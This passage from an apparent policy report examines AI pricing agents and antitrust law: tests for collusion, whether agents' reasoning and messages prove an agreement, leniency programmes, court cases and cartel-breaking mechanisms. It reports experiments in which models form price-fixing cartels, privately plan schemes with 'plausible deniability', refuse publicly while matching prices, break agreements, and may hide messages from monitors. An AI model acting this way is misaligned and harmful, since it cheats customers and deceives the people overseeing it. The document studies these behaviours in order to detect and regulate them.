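Any such list can be so broad that it bans software that helps firms respond to changes in demand, or so narrow that it misses collusive software. Carissimo and colleagues interpret the proposal as a ban on every algorithm that reacts to rivals' past prices, which they consider unrealistic. Hartline and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a ban on a defined set of algorithms. The narrower version is easier to defend because a firm that matches a competitor's discount is often simply competing.

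If failing the test were illegal in itself, which US lawyers call a per se rule, firms could check their software in advance. Under the rule of reason, a court would consider the circumstances of the market. A regret audit can serve as a per se rule if the authority knows the seller's costs fairly well. Otherwise a court would have to decide which costs are plausible.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that agents that reason step by step should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. In its experiments, agents based on DeepSeek-R1 tended towards collusive prices even when their prompts told them not to collude, so an authority cannot rely on a firm's instructions in place of a test.

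The paper answers the objection that this holds software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's price. It argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people only because it is hard to sustain and almost impossible to prove, and that AI agents may change both. This is a good argument for testing the agents but a weaker one for presuming, as the paper proposes, that they will collude unless their owners show otherwise, since only one of the nine prompted models in Tran and Yu's pricing tests punished price cuts.

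Certifying a single agent may also be of little use, because whether it colludes depends on the agents it meets. Eschenbaum and Meylahn took Q-learning agents that had learned to collude with one partner and matched them with agents from other markets. The average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Conversely, an agent that competes with every partner in a test could learn to collude with a new one after its release. An authority would therefore have to test combinations of agents and repeat the tests as firms change their software.

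## Are an agent's reasoning and messages evidence of collusion?

Authorities usually prove a cartel with emails, notes and testimony, because prices alone can't show that firms reached an understanding. An agent that runs on a language model can't testify, but before it sets a price it may write out its reasoning and a plan for the next round. Some agents can also email each other.

An agent's private note may show why it chose its price. To prove an agreement, an investigator also has to show that the firms' agents dealt with each other, and evidence of that is more likely to be in their messages.

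### Writing about price wars

The agents that Fish and colleagues tested wrote plans because they would otherwise have remembered nothing from one round to the next. In the 42 two-firm runs described earlier, the plans contained 88,419 sentences. The researchers found "price war" or "pricing war" in 239 of them, or about one in 370.

A sentence that mentions a price war could be a plan to start one. The researchers therefore used software that represents meaning as a list of numbers to compare each sentence with examples of starting a price war and examples of avoiding one. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the examples of avoiding one. About 60 per cent of those came from agents with the prompt about profitability, which also led to the higher prices.

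This is only a correlation, since the prompt could have raised prices and separately made agents write about price wars. To test whether the text itself affected prices, the researchers went back to rounds 2 to 13 of each finished run, deleted one agent's notes and gave it a single sentence about avoiding a price war as its plan. They did this with three such sentences for each agent in turn, which produced 3,024 new prices. These averaged 0.039 higher than the original prices in the same rounds, compared with a gap of 0.45 between the Nash and monopoly prices.

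The researchers also inserted four sentences about undercutting, with the notes deleted in the same way, and prices fell by 0.038. Deleting the notes might have raised prices by itself, but it can't explain the gap of nearly 0.08 between the two kinds of sentence, because they were deleted in both cases. So what an agent writes in its plan does affect its price. The experiment measured only the next price, early in a run, so it doesn't show how much of the high price 250 rounds later came from such plans.

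The inserted warning raised prices by 0.058 for agents with the prompt about selling more, but by only 0.020 for those with the prompt about profitability. Fish and colleagues infer that the second group was already inclined to avoid price wars, even though its plans seldom mentioned them. If so, an investigator who searched the plans for incriminating sentences would miss most of what kept prices high.

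Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the text search with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, without inserting any plans. The profitability prompt again led to higher prices, and agents with that prompt wrote 73.5 per cent of the sentences about avoiding price wars. But when a rival's price changed by 10 cents, they moved their own by only about 0.8 cents in the next round, compared with 1.7 cents for agents with the other prompt. In the GPT-4 experiment, agents with the profitability prompt reacted more strongly than the others. Writing about avoiding a price war may therefore show that an agent is reluctant to cut its price, but it is poor evidence that the agent would punish a rival for doing so.

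Tran and Yu forced agents to cut prices, so they could check directly whether agents retaliated. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its replies, and the open models in up to 16 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Two agents could each keep their prices high for fear of a price war that neither would start, and their notes would look like those of a cartel whose members would retaliate.

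### Do agents give their real reasons?

Lee and Park compared what agents wrote with what they did, using nine models in two-firm markets and eight of them in three-firm markets. Each market ran for 300 rounds, and the agents had to reason step by step before choosing a price.

In the two-firm markets, a separate language model listed the causal claims in each agent's reasoning, for example that the competitor's price affected the agent's own. The researchers then looked for the same links in the data. Their main test, known as Granger causality, asks whether past values of one quantity help to predict another. They scored how well the two lists agreed, with a formula that simplifies to

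accuracy = overlap/2 + direction/3 + 1/6.

Overlap is the number of links that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. Direction is the share of the common links that point the same way on both lists. If an agent claims three links, the data support three, and two links appear on both lists and point the same way, the overlap is 2/4 and the direction score is 1, so the accuracy is 0.75. Two lists with no links in common still have an accuracy of 0.17.

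With three firms, the researchers used a simpler measure, comparing the rivals an agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped predict the agent's own prices. The two accuracy columns below are therefore on different scales.

| Model | Collusion index, two firms | Accuracy, two firms | Collusion index, three firms | Accuracy, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
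| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | −0.68 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | −0.59 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | −1.57 | 0.33 |

The models at the top of the table don't have the lowest accuracy, although they should if agents colluded by hiding their reasons. GPT-5 had the second-highest index and the most accurate account in both kinds of market. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, ranked second from the bottom in accuracy with two firms but third of eight with three. Lee and Park put it below the median of the open models in the three-firm markets, but their own figures contradict this. They also report a rank correlation of −0.30 between collusion and accuracy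 in the two-firm markets, but the scores in the table give +0.50. With only nine models, either figure could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the agents had nothing to hide, since their prompts did not present high prices as wrong. Competitive sellers, like colluding ones, can also truthfully say that a rival's price affects their own. The least accurate models were mostly small ones that priced so badly they earned less than the Nash profit, which suggests incompetence more than deceit.

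The test may also misjudge agents that collude well, because it can find a link only if prices move. In one three-firm market, the Sonnet agents mentioned all their rivals, but the data showed just one of the six possible links. When setting prices, the agents may have ignored most of the rivals they mentioned, or prices may have been too steady for the test to detect the other links. In the second case, the test would count a truthful note about a rival's likely response as inaccurate.

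Lee and Park also compared the agents' stated attitudes with their prices. They used keywords to label each round's reasoning as cooperative, competitive or neutral, and labelled each price by whether it was above, below or close to the rival's previous one. Attitudes and prices matched best for the two Claude models, which wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. The open models never used cooperative language, even though Mistral's profits were slightly above the competitive level. This measure is crude, because two agents that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral. It also compares totals for the whole run, so an agent could get a perfect score even if its words and prices never matched in the same round.

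Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion, which seems right. Their title goes further and says that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion, but anyone who read the Claude agents' reasoning would have found the cooperation. It is hard to know whose reasoning to read, because a check for contradictions between words and prices would have flagged neither the Claude models nor GPT-5. The Claude models' stated attitudes matched their prices, and GPT-5's account of its reasons was the most accurate.

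Asking pricing agents for an explanation written for outsiders may not help much in detecting collusion. Anto and Vazquez's *Oversight is Not Compliance* compared agents' private notes, public justifications and answers to a disclosure question, and found that none reliably revealed the agents' strategy. Asking the model directly protects a merchant no better. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them into collusion, it answered that it would not.

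### When agents can write to each other

Agents that can exchange messages have proposed fixing prices outright. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niches, which between human managers would be an offer to divide the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

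When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the matching prices are much weaker evidence, because firms with equal costs that compete for the same customers may also charge the same price. Anthropic also does not report how far these prices were above the competitive level.

Andon Labs has run a longer series of tests, in which each agent manages a vending machine at the same location as its competitors for a simulated year and can email them. Each agent is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an early round.

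Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 and wrote about coordination more than twice as often per email.

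Fable 5's private reasoning is more incriminating than anything in the pricing experiments. In one run, the model wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A note like that from a manager would be strong evidence of the manager's intent, but it is unclear whose intent an agent's note would show.

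The same reasoning is also grounds for caution about the tests, because it shows that the model knew its customers were not real. Andon Labs thinks this often helped the model justify its actions. Awareness of the simulation can also discourage collusion. In one passage quoted in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model turned down a chance to coordinate a price increase because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a later test does not prove that the model would behave the same way in a live business. The instruction to do whatever it takes probably affects behavior as well.

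These experiments show that current models can propose, accept and carry out a price-fixing agreement without a person suggesting it. We can't infer from them how often agents would do so in a real market.

### Promises broken and refusals that mislead

An explicit agreement between agents may have no effect on prices. In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models emailed each other under pseudonyms. Each was paying $1.50 for a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. The others agreed. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, according to an account quoted in Reece (2026).

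Sol's email would be good evidence of an agreement, and the law forbids the agreement itself. But it would be a very misleading basis for estimating customers' losses, because Sol mainly used the agreement to trick competitors into charging more than it did. Tran and Yu found that trading agents in a simulated financial market did little to back up their proposals to act together. When allowed to send one message per round, the agents made such proposals in 79 to 84 per cent of messages, but none of them punished a trader for breaking ranks or threatened to do so.

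An agent's refusal to collude can also mislead. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* recounts that Fable 5 once answered an invitation to join a cartel with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching prices without an agreement is generally legal, so the refusal may have been accurate, but customers could have paid the same high price with or without an agreement.

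Agents might also hide messages inside text that looks harmless, so the absence of any visible proposal does not prove that they never communicated.

### What a log can prove

An investigator would look for three pieces of evidence of a common understanding: a proposal from one agent, a reply from another, and prices that then changed as agreed. The Anthropic experiment produced the first two, and a real case could add the price changes. A log with all three would be at least as clear as the emails in many human cartel cases, and it would include exact times.

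Private reasoning alone cannot prove that agents agreed to collude, even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose two agents each write that they will keep their price high because the other will probably follow. Both notes truthfully describe tacit collusion, but neither shows that the agents exchanged anything but prices. Such notes are more useful as supporting evidence, for example to show how an agent understood an ambiguous message.

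An agent's reasoning and messages also deserve less weight than a manager's notes. A manager who writes down a plan to fix prices takes a risk, which is one reason to believe the note. An agent writes because its instructions tell it to, and it may produce a different plan if run again. One alarming sentence among thousands may have had no influence on any price.

An innocent log is weak evidence for the opposite reason, since agents can keep prices high without writing anything incriminating.

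Pricing agents can write so much text that software would have to do most of the reading. Fish and colleagues' agents wrote about 3.5 sentences of plans for every price. At that rate, a shop that repriced 10,000 products every hour would generate about 840,000 sentences a day, of which about 2,300 would mention a price war. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a language model rated game logs for illegality out of 10, and gave the top score to an agent that told other sellers what price to ask and proposed taking turns at the best price. An investigator can use such a score to decide which logs to read first, but it measures how bad the messages sound, so Sol's broken promise would also rate highly.

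### Who should keep the records?

An agent's notes and messages are easy to discard. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. That compliance expectation does not cover which records a firm should keep, or for how long.

The seller that uses the agent is the obvious one to keep records of its reasoning and messages, since it profits from the prices, but it may not have all of them. A software supplier may write the prompt and store the notes, the model's developer may process each request, and a marketplace may carry the messages. A rule that applied only to sellers could miss much of this evidence. Where agents use pseudonyms, as in the July vending test, someone must also record which firm each agent worked for.

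A useful record would contain the prompt, the exact version of the model, the market history the agent saw, its notes, every message it sent or received, and the price it set. With these, an investigator could reverse the inserted-plan experiment by restoring the agent to the round in question, removing the suspicious sentence and checking whether the price falls. The investigator would have to repeat the test many times, and couldn't run it at all if the developer had withdrawn the model.

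Firms that expect investigators to read their agents' logs have an incentive to make the agents write less. Even if a rule required agents to record a reason for every price, the recorded reason might not be the real one, so an authority would still have to test how an agent responds when a rival cuts its price.

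## Who can confess when software sets the prices?

A leniency programme needs an offence, a penalty worth escaping and someone who knows enough to report. All three are present when managers agree on prices and then use software to carry out the agreement. Some may be missing when competitors take pricing advice from the same supplier, and all three may be missing when separate agents learn by themselves to keep prices high.

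### The poster sellers

GB eye, a UK poster producer, sold to other retailers and directly to the public on Amazon. Trod, an important wholesale customer, also sold on Amazon and complained that GB eye kept undercutting it. In March 2011 the two firms agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon unless another seller was cheaper, according to the CMA's decision against them, *Case 50223* (2016).

GB eye first tried to follow Trod's prices by hand, beginning with 30 products, but it had too many listings to keep this up. In April it bought a repricing tool and set it to undercut other sellers by 25 pence but to match Trod where Trod was cheapest. Trod used a different tool and put GB eye on its "ignore list" so that the tool would not undercut GB eye. A GB eye employee soon told colleagues that the two firms' prices were the same on 99 per cent of listings.

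The two companies still needed to communicate after they started using the software. In the first weeks, GB eye lowered about five prices to Trod's level to check whether Trod's program was still undercutting it. Trod accused GB eye of lying and threatened to take it off the ignore list and sell its posters at a loss. Staff were still emailing each other about pricing faults in 2015, so GB eye had years of written evidence to hand over.

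GB eye applied to the CMA for leniency in July 2015. It provided emails and a statement, and three of its staff gave interviews. In 2016, the CMA announced full immunity for GB eye and a fine of £163,371 for Trod.

By the time GB eye applied, an American investigation was already public. In April 2015 prosecutors had charged David Topkins, a former executive of another online poster seller, with fixing prices on Amazon in the United States. The Department of Justice alleges in *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* that the conspirators wrote code to set prices as they had agreed. Topkins agreed to plead guilty, pay $20,000 and help the continuing investigation.

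GB eye came forward about three months later. This fits the confession game, in which a greater risk of detection makes confession more attractive, although the timing may be a coincidence. The department didn't say in its announcement whether a confession had started the American case.

Trod and its managing director, Daniel Aston, fared much worse than GB eye. Trod pleaded guilty in the United States in August 2016. That December, Aston agreed not to serve as a director of any British company for five years (Querée and Nakhwal, 2016, *An easier route to individual liability for cartel conduct*). He was a fugitive from the American charges until his arrest in Spain in 2018. He pleaded guilty in January 2019 and received a six-month sentence (Department of Justice, *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months*).

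People outside the two firms also saw parts of the scheme. When Trod complained in 2012 that its tool was "not ignoring GB posters", an employee of its software supplier corrected the settings. GB eye's software supplier helped it with the rule that matched Trod's prices. These exchanges do not show that either supplier knew about the agreement. The CMA considered investigating whether GB eye's supplier had facilitated it, but decided this was not a priority.

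### One supplier, many clients

In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common third party (the hub), such as a software supplier. The competitors may never contact each other, so it is difficult to determine whether they have agreed to anything.

The European Union's leading case concerns Eturas, a Lithuanian company whose booking system many travel agencies used. In August 2009 Eturas sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3 per cent cap on online discounts, and changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law. One agency had reported the cap and received immunity, so leniency can work even when the only link between competitors is a shared system.

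In January 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court could presume an agency had taken part if the agency knew of the message and did nothing. Merely sending the message did not prove that every agency had read it. An agency that had read it could rebut the presumption by objecting publicly, reporting the cap to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as regular discounts above the cap. The ruling gave agencies a reason to report even without a leniency programme, because reporting helped show that they had not joined.

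A scheme with many clients should also be fragile. Suppose 30 competitors know they are colluding through one supplier. As in the confession game, each faces a fine of 100 and expects another 30 in profit, and the authority will never discover the scheme on its own. If each of the other 29 has a 2 per cent chance of confessing, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one will. A client then loses about 28 on average if it stays silent and about 24 if it confesses, so it should confess. But clients have this reason to confess only if they realise they are part of a scheme.

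Leniency also has little to offer firms in a civil case like the American one against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software. ProPublica's journalists drew attention to the software in 2022. Two years later the Justice Department and several states sued, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The department's leniency programme protects firms from criminal prosecution, which RealPage and its clients did not face in this case.

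In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data that were at least 12 months old. It would have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned rents between landlords, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would also help the department in its case against landlords, much as a leniency applicant helps to convict its partners.

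RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no fine, so there would have been no fine to share with an employee who had reported it. Landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million to settle tenants' private lawsuits. Immunity from prosecution would not have cancelled the tenants' claims.

### The same hotel software in two courts

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City filed separate lawsuits over pricing software from the same supplier, Cendyn. The hotel company Caesars was a defendant in both cases, but two federal appeals courts reached opposite results.

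The Las Vegas guests lost *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* in the Ninth Circuit in 2025. They had originally claimed that the hotels agreed with each other to use the software and follow its recommendations. On appeal they dropped this claim and argued only that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

The court replied that a licence to receive advice did not limit how a hotel could compete. In its example, several hotels hire the same market-research firm, learn the same things about their guests and may charge more as a result, yet each still has an incentive to take customers from the others. The plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court said that such sharing might change its analysis. It also left open whether a firm may give an outsider binding control over its prices.

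The Third Circuit let the Atlantic City guests continue their case in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), decided on 29 July. The guests alleged that Cendyn's software did combine the hotels' confidential prices and occupancy figures, that the hotels knew this, and that they accepted the software's recommendations 90 per cent of the time. Managers needed special permission to override a price, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode one.

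Under American law, similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement. Guests also need "plus factors", such as a motive to collude, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The court found all of these in the complaint. The hotels had lost money for years, and a Cendyn executive had advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". In 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 per cent more for them.

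The court thought it especially telling that hotels with casinos would accept more empty rooms, since guests also gamble, and it could think of no explanation except collusion. But filling rooms to attract gamblers may have become less important. According to the court's own footnotes, gambling's share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72 to 55 per cent between 2017 and 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 per cent. Higher room rates would themselves explain part of that change.

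The Ninth and Third Circuit rulings can mostly be reconciled, although Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) see a potential conflict between them in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the hotels had no agreement because the guests had dropped that claim, whereas whether an agreement existed was the main question in the Third Circuit. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* also stresses the alleged pooling of confidential data, which was missing from the Las Vegas case.

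Neither court decided how the software works, because at this stage a court assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a case. The Atlantic City guests must still prove their claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026, three months before the Atlantic City ruling.

Such uncertainty makes leniency less attractive, just as a weak investigator would. Suppose a hotel is certain that an authority will examine its software, but thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a court will find an offence. If the fine is 100, its expected penalty is 25, less than the 30 in profit that it would give up by confessing. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 40 and it should confess.

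### Who knows enough to report?

A client knows what data it sends to the supplier and how often it follows the advice, but it may not know whether the software uses its competitors' data. The Third Circuit said guests could not be expected to explain how Cendyn's private software worked before they had access to evidence. Some of Cendyn's clients may know little more than the guests did. A manager who attended a supplier's meeting about avoiding price wars would have much more to report.

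The supplier would make the best witness because it can see the code, the data and all of its clients. It also has the most to lose, since a confession could drive away every client. It has a reason to confess only if it is itself liable. Under European law it can be, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a consultancy could be fined for helping to run a cartel in a market where it sold nothing. The CMA also warns suppliers that they may be liable if they advise competitors using confidential information from each of them, or help them exchange such information.

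An engineer at the supplier may know as much as the company does and would not lose the clients' fees by reporting it. Britain's whistleblower reward expressly covers information about algorithmic collusion. An engineer can show which data go into a recommendation, but may not know what the clients understood or promised. The engineer might also see nothing wrong with combining data, since it often improves a forecast. Lawyers would then need evidence from a client as well.

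### What Britain's new guidance changes

Britain's new leniency guidance helps firms that are unsure whether they have anything to confess. The CMA says firms can now seek leniency for exchanging competitively sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Information is sensitive if it makes competitors less uncertain about one another's plans and could influence how they compete.

A client can break the law without receiving a competitor's data directly. It is enough that the data influence the recommendations and that the client could reasonably expect this, even if nobody told it. Managers therefore have a reason to ask their supplier where the data come from, because they may be liable even if they never ask, and a worrying answer gives them something to report.

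Firms can also get confidential advice on whether their conduct counts as a cartel, usually without giving their names. CMA (2025) explains that if the authority says yes, the authority must accept a leniency application for that conduct. It may still withdraw leniency if it concludes after a full investigation that there was no cartel, but a firm that applied in good faith would keep some protection. The authority expects such withdrawals to be extremely rare.

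An applicant must intend to admit taking part in a cartel, but it need not formally admit an offence until it signs a leniency agreement, shortly before the authority sets out its case. This matters when firms share pricing software, because a firm may know what happened long before it knows whether that was illegal. The first firm to report can gain immunity from a fine and avoid exclusion from public contracts because of the cartel, and its cooperating staff can escape prosecution and bans on serving as directors.

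The guidance mainly covers arrangements between competitors, so buying pricing advice from a supplier is not enough for a firm to use it. Independent pricing is still not a cartel under the guidance, so two firms whose separate agents learned to keep prices high would have nothing to admit.

Authorities have begun to investigate shared pricing tools. The CMA opened its first major case of this kind on 2 March 2026, into suspected information sharing between hotels through algorithms. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, European Commission officials had confirmed several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing by that month. The Commission was also preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion.

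Some other European cases sound similar but raise different questions. The Dutch and Italian authorities are investigating airlines over dynamic pricing. Germany has banned a large online platform from using algorithms to influence independent sellers' prices, treating this as an abuse of the platform's power. A company can commit that kind of offence alone, so there may be no other participant who could confess.

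### When nobody agreed to anything

Suppose two firms buy pricing agents from different suppliers and exchange no messages or confidential data, but the agents learn to punish each other's price cuts. This is almost certainly legal in the United States. The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed that firms may deliberately set similar prices after watching each other, as long as they do not agree to do so.

The plus factors would not help much in proving an agreement. The Third Circuit accepted that in a market with few firms, a motive to collude and a reluctance to cut prices may show only that each firm expects the others to respond. Two independent agents might produce no other evidence. British law also requires an agreement or a concerted practice, meaning some form of coordination between the firms.

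We can put this into the confession game by setting the fine and the risk of detection to zero. Reporting then never leaves a firm better off. Two firms that stay silent each expect another 30 in profit. If one of them reports, both keep that profit when the authority can do nothing and lose it when the authority can bring prices down.

Firms also have no reason to fear being second to report, because neither pays a fine. Even a firm that is certain its rival will report gains nothing by reporting first.

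A large enough reward would still make reporting worthwhile, but taxpayers would have to fund it because there would be no fines. Employees could not expect a reward either, because neither the American nor the British scheme would pay without an offence.

The managers may not know that their pricing agents are colluding. Harrington's two booksellers saw only that their profits had risen, and a good pricing program could have produced that result without collusion. To learn more, they would have to test how their agents respond to a price cut. Under present law, a manager who ran such a test and found that the agent punishes price cuts could leave it running.

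Agents that email each other are different, because an explicit promise to fix prices may be an agreement even if no person wrote it. According to the Paul, Weiss memo, both the Commission and the CMA hold firms fully responsible for what their algorithms do. If courts agree, a firm that found such a promise in its logs would have an offence to report and strong evidence of it. Its rival might find the promise first, so someone would need to read the logs regularly.

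### A wider meaning of "agreement"

Courts could close the gap by treating more conduct as an agreement. Using the Eturas ruling as a model, a court could presume that a firm had joined a scheme if the firm learned that its agent and a rival's were punishing each other's price cuts, and then kept its agent running. The firm would then face a penalty, and a manager would know enough to confess.

But the travel agencies had all received the same message from a company they shared. Two firms with separate agents have received only each other's prices. Even if each learns privately that its agent punishes price cuts, neither has told the other that it will go along. Calling this an agreement would come close to banning a sensible response to competitors, which Judge Breyer thought a court could not do.

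A broad rule could also catch harmless tools. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formula in a spreadsheet. The court answered that the hotels were accused of much more, including pooling confidential data and knowing that competitors would not undercut them. That reasoning protects ordinary spreadsheets, but it does not cover separate agents that share no data.

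A rule based on what managers know also discourages firms from testing their software, because the results could make them liable while ignorance would protect them. A cautious lawyer would advise against testing, so such a rule would also have to require firms to test.

### Duties to test and report

The CMA already advises firms to examine the data and methods behind their pricing tools. For language models, it suggests trying different prompts to see how prices change and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Parliament could make such checks compulsory. An authority could then fine a firm for failing to test its agent, without having to prove an agreement between firms.

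A duty to test would not by itself start a race to confess, because each firm that skipped its tests would commit a separate offence, which its rival might know nothing about. A duty to report the results could restore the race. Suppose each firm must report if it knows that the agents punish price cuts, and faces a fine of 100 if it stays silent. Suppose also that the authority would never find out on its own, but would check the other firm's tests if one firm reported.

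Let q be the chance that the rival reports. Silence is worth

30 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 30 − 130q,

and reporting is worth 0, since it ends the high prices but avoids the fine. A firm should therefore report if q is above about 23 per cent. In the original confession game without outside detection, the threshold was 37.5 per cent. It is lower here because two firms that both report have both obeyed the law, so neither pays.

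This depends on tests that give clear answers, and the available tests often don't. Firms might report every odd price movement to be safe, or choose a weak test that would find nothing. A small shop with a cheap repricing tool would also find it hard to justify the cost of testing. It would make more sense for the supplier to test a tool once for all the shops that use it, although testing one agent can miss collusion that appears only with certain rivals.

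### California and New York

American states have passed narrower laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more people use and that take competitors' data into account. It bans using or supplying such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends.

The law makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Firms that did agree therefore take a greater risk by staying silent. A common repricing tool could fall within the definition, and perhaps so could a language model that several shops use to read competitors' prices. But sharing the tool is not enough for liability without a conspiracy or coercion, so the law does not make tacit collusion illegal.

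New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rented homes. It restricts software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord can break the law by knowingly or recklessly following such recommendations. This test is much easier to apply than one that requires proof of a meeting of minds, and it gives landlords a clearer idea of whether they have something to report.

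The clearer rule may also stop useful advice. RealPage challenged the New York law in court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts lawful speech. Both laws depend on landlords or other sellers sharing a tool, so two firms with separately developed agents could avoid them.

### Remedies without an offence

Britain's market investigations don't require proof of an agreement, and they can cover firms that don't share a pricing tool. The competition authority examines whether some feature of a market harms competition and, if it does, can order changes. If pricing agents kept prices high, the authority might restrict how they respond to rivals or require firms to use different software. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023.

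This suits tacit collusion better than a trial does, because it does not require firms to have done anything wrong. But an investigation can take up to two years, by which time the firms may have replaced their agents several times. An order that is too strict could also prevent firms from matching a competitor's discount.

The threat of an investigation does not make firms confess either. Suppose the authority has a 50 per cent chance of finding the market and ending the high prices. A firm that stays silent still gains 15 on average, while one that reports gains nothing. The authority could make reporting worthwhile by imposing expensive monitoring on every firm except the first to report. At the same chance of intervention, the monitoring would have to cost each silent firm more than 30, which would amount to a fine for legal conduct.

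Buyers have a better reason to report, because they gain when prices fall. A large buyer may notice from years of purchase records that several suppliers raise their prices together. It cannot see the suppliers' software, so it could tell an authority where to look, but the authority would have to find out why prices are high.

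## Can AI agents be given reasons to break or report collusion?

A firm whose pricing agent has learned to keep prices high may have nothing to confess and no wish to stop it. But the agent sets the price, usually by estimating which price will earn the most. A marketplace or an authority could therefore try to change what is profitable for the agent by rewarding it for cutting its price or reporting its rivals.

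### Protecting the seller that cuts first

Some economists advise large buyers to "help the cheater": if one supplier quietly undercuts a cartel, the buyer should not tell the others. Banerjee (2023), in *A Mechanism for Destabilizing Cartels*, turns this advice into a guarantee that an online platform could offer its sellers, called the two-stage price-drop rule:

- The platform announces the rule and waits one round, so that it has starting prices for comparison.
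- One seller cuts its price.
- In a later round, at least one other seller cuts its price too, as it would to punish the first.
- From then on, the platform tops up the first seller's revenue to what it was in the round when it made its cut.

The protected seller must hold its reduced price for one round, then stay within the range of prices that the punishing sellers last charged. Otherwise it could sell a single unit at a very high price and collect almost the whole guarantee. It also must not sell more units than it did when it first cut its price.

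In the standard test market, an agent that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 sells about 62 units per round and takes in 104. If its rival punishes it by charging the Nash price of 1.47 and the agent matches that price, the agent sells 47 units and takes in 69. Under the rule, the platform then adds about 34 per round, or 72 cents a unit.

| First seller's profit per round | Without the rule | With the rule |
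|---|---|---|
| Both charge the monopoly price | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| It undercuts the other | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Both charge the Nash price afterwards | 22.3 | about 56 |

The last figure is higher than the profit from cheating because the seller keeps the same revenue while making 15 fewer units.

A patient seller would leave its price alone without the rule, but the rule makes undercutting profitable however patient the seller is. It protects only a seller that cuts its price before its rivals do. Banerjee proves that sellers who understand this will all drop to the Nash price at once. No seller then makes a second cut, so the platform never has to pay.

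### What the promise could cost

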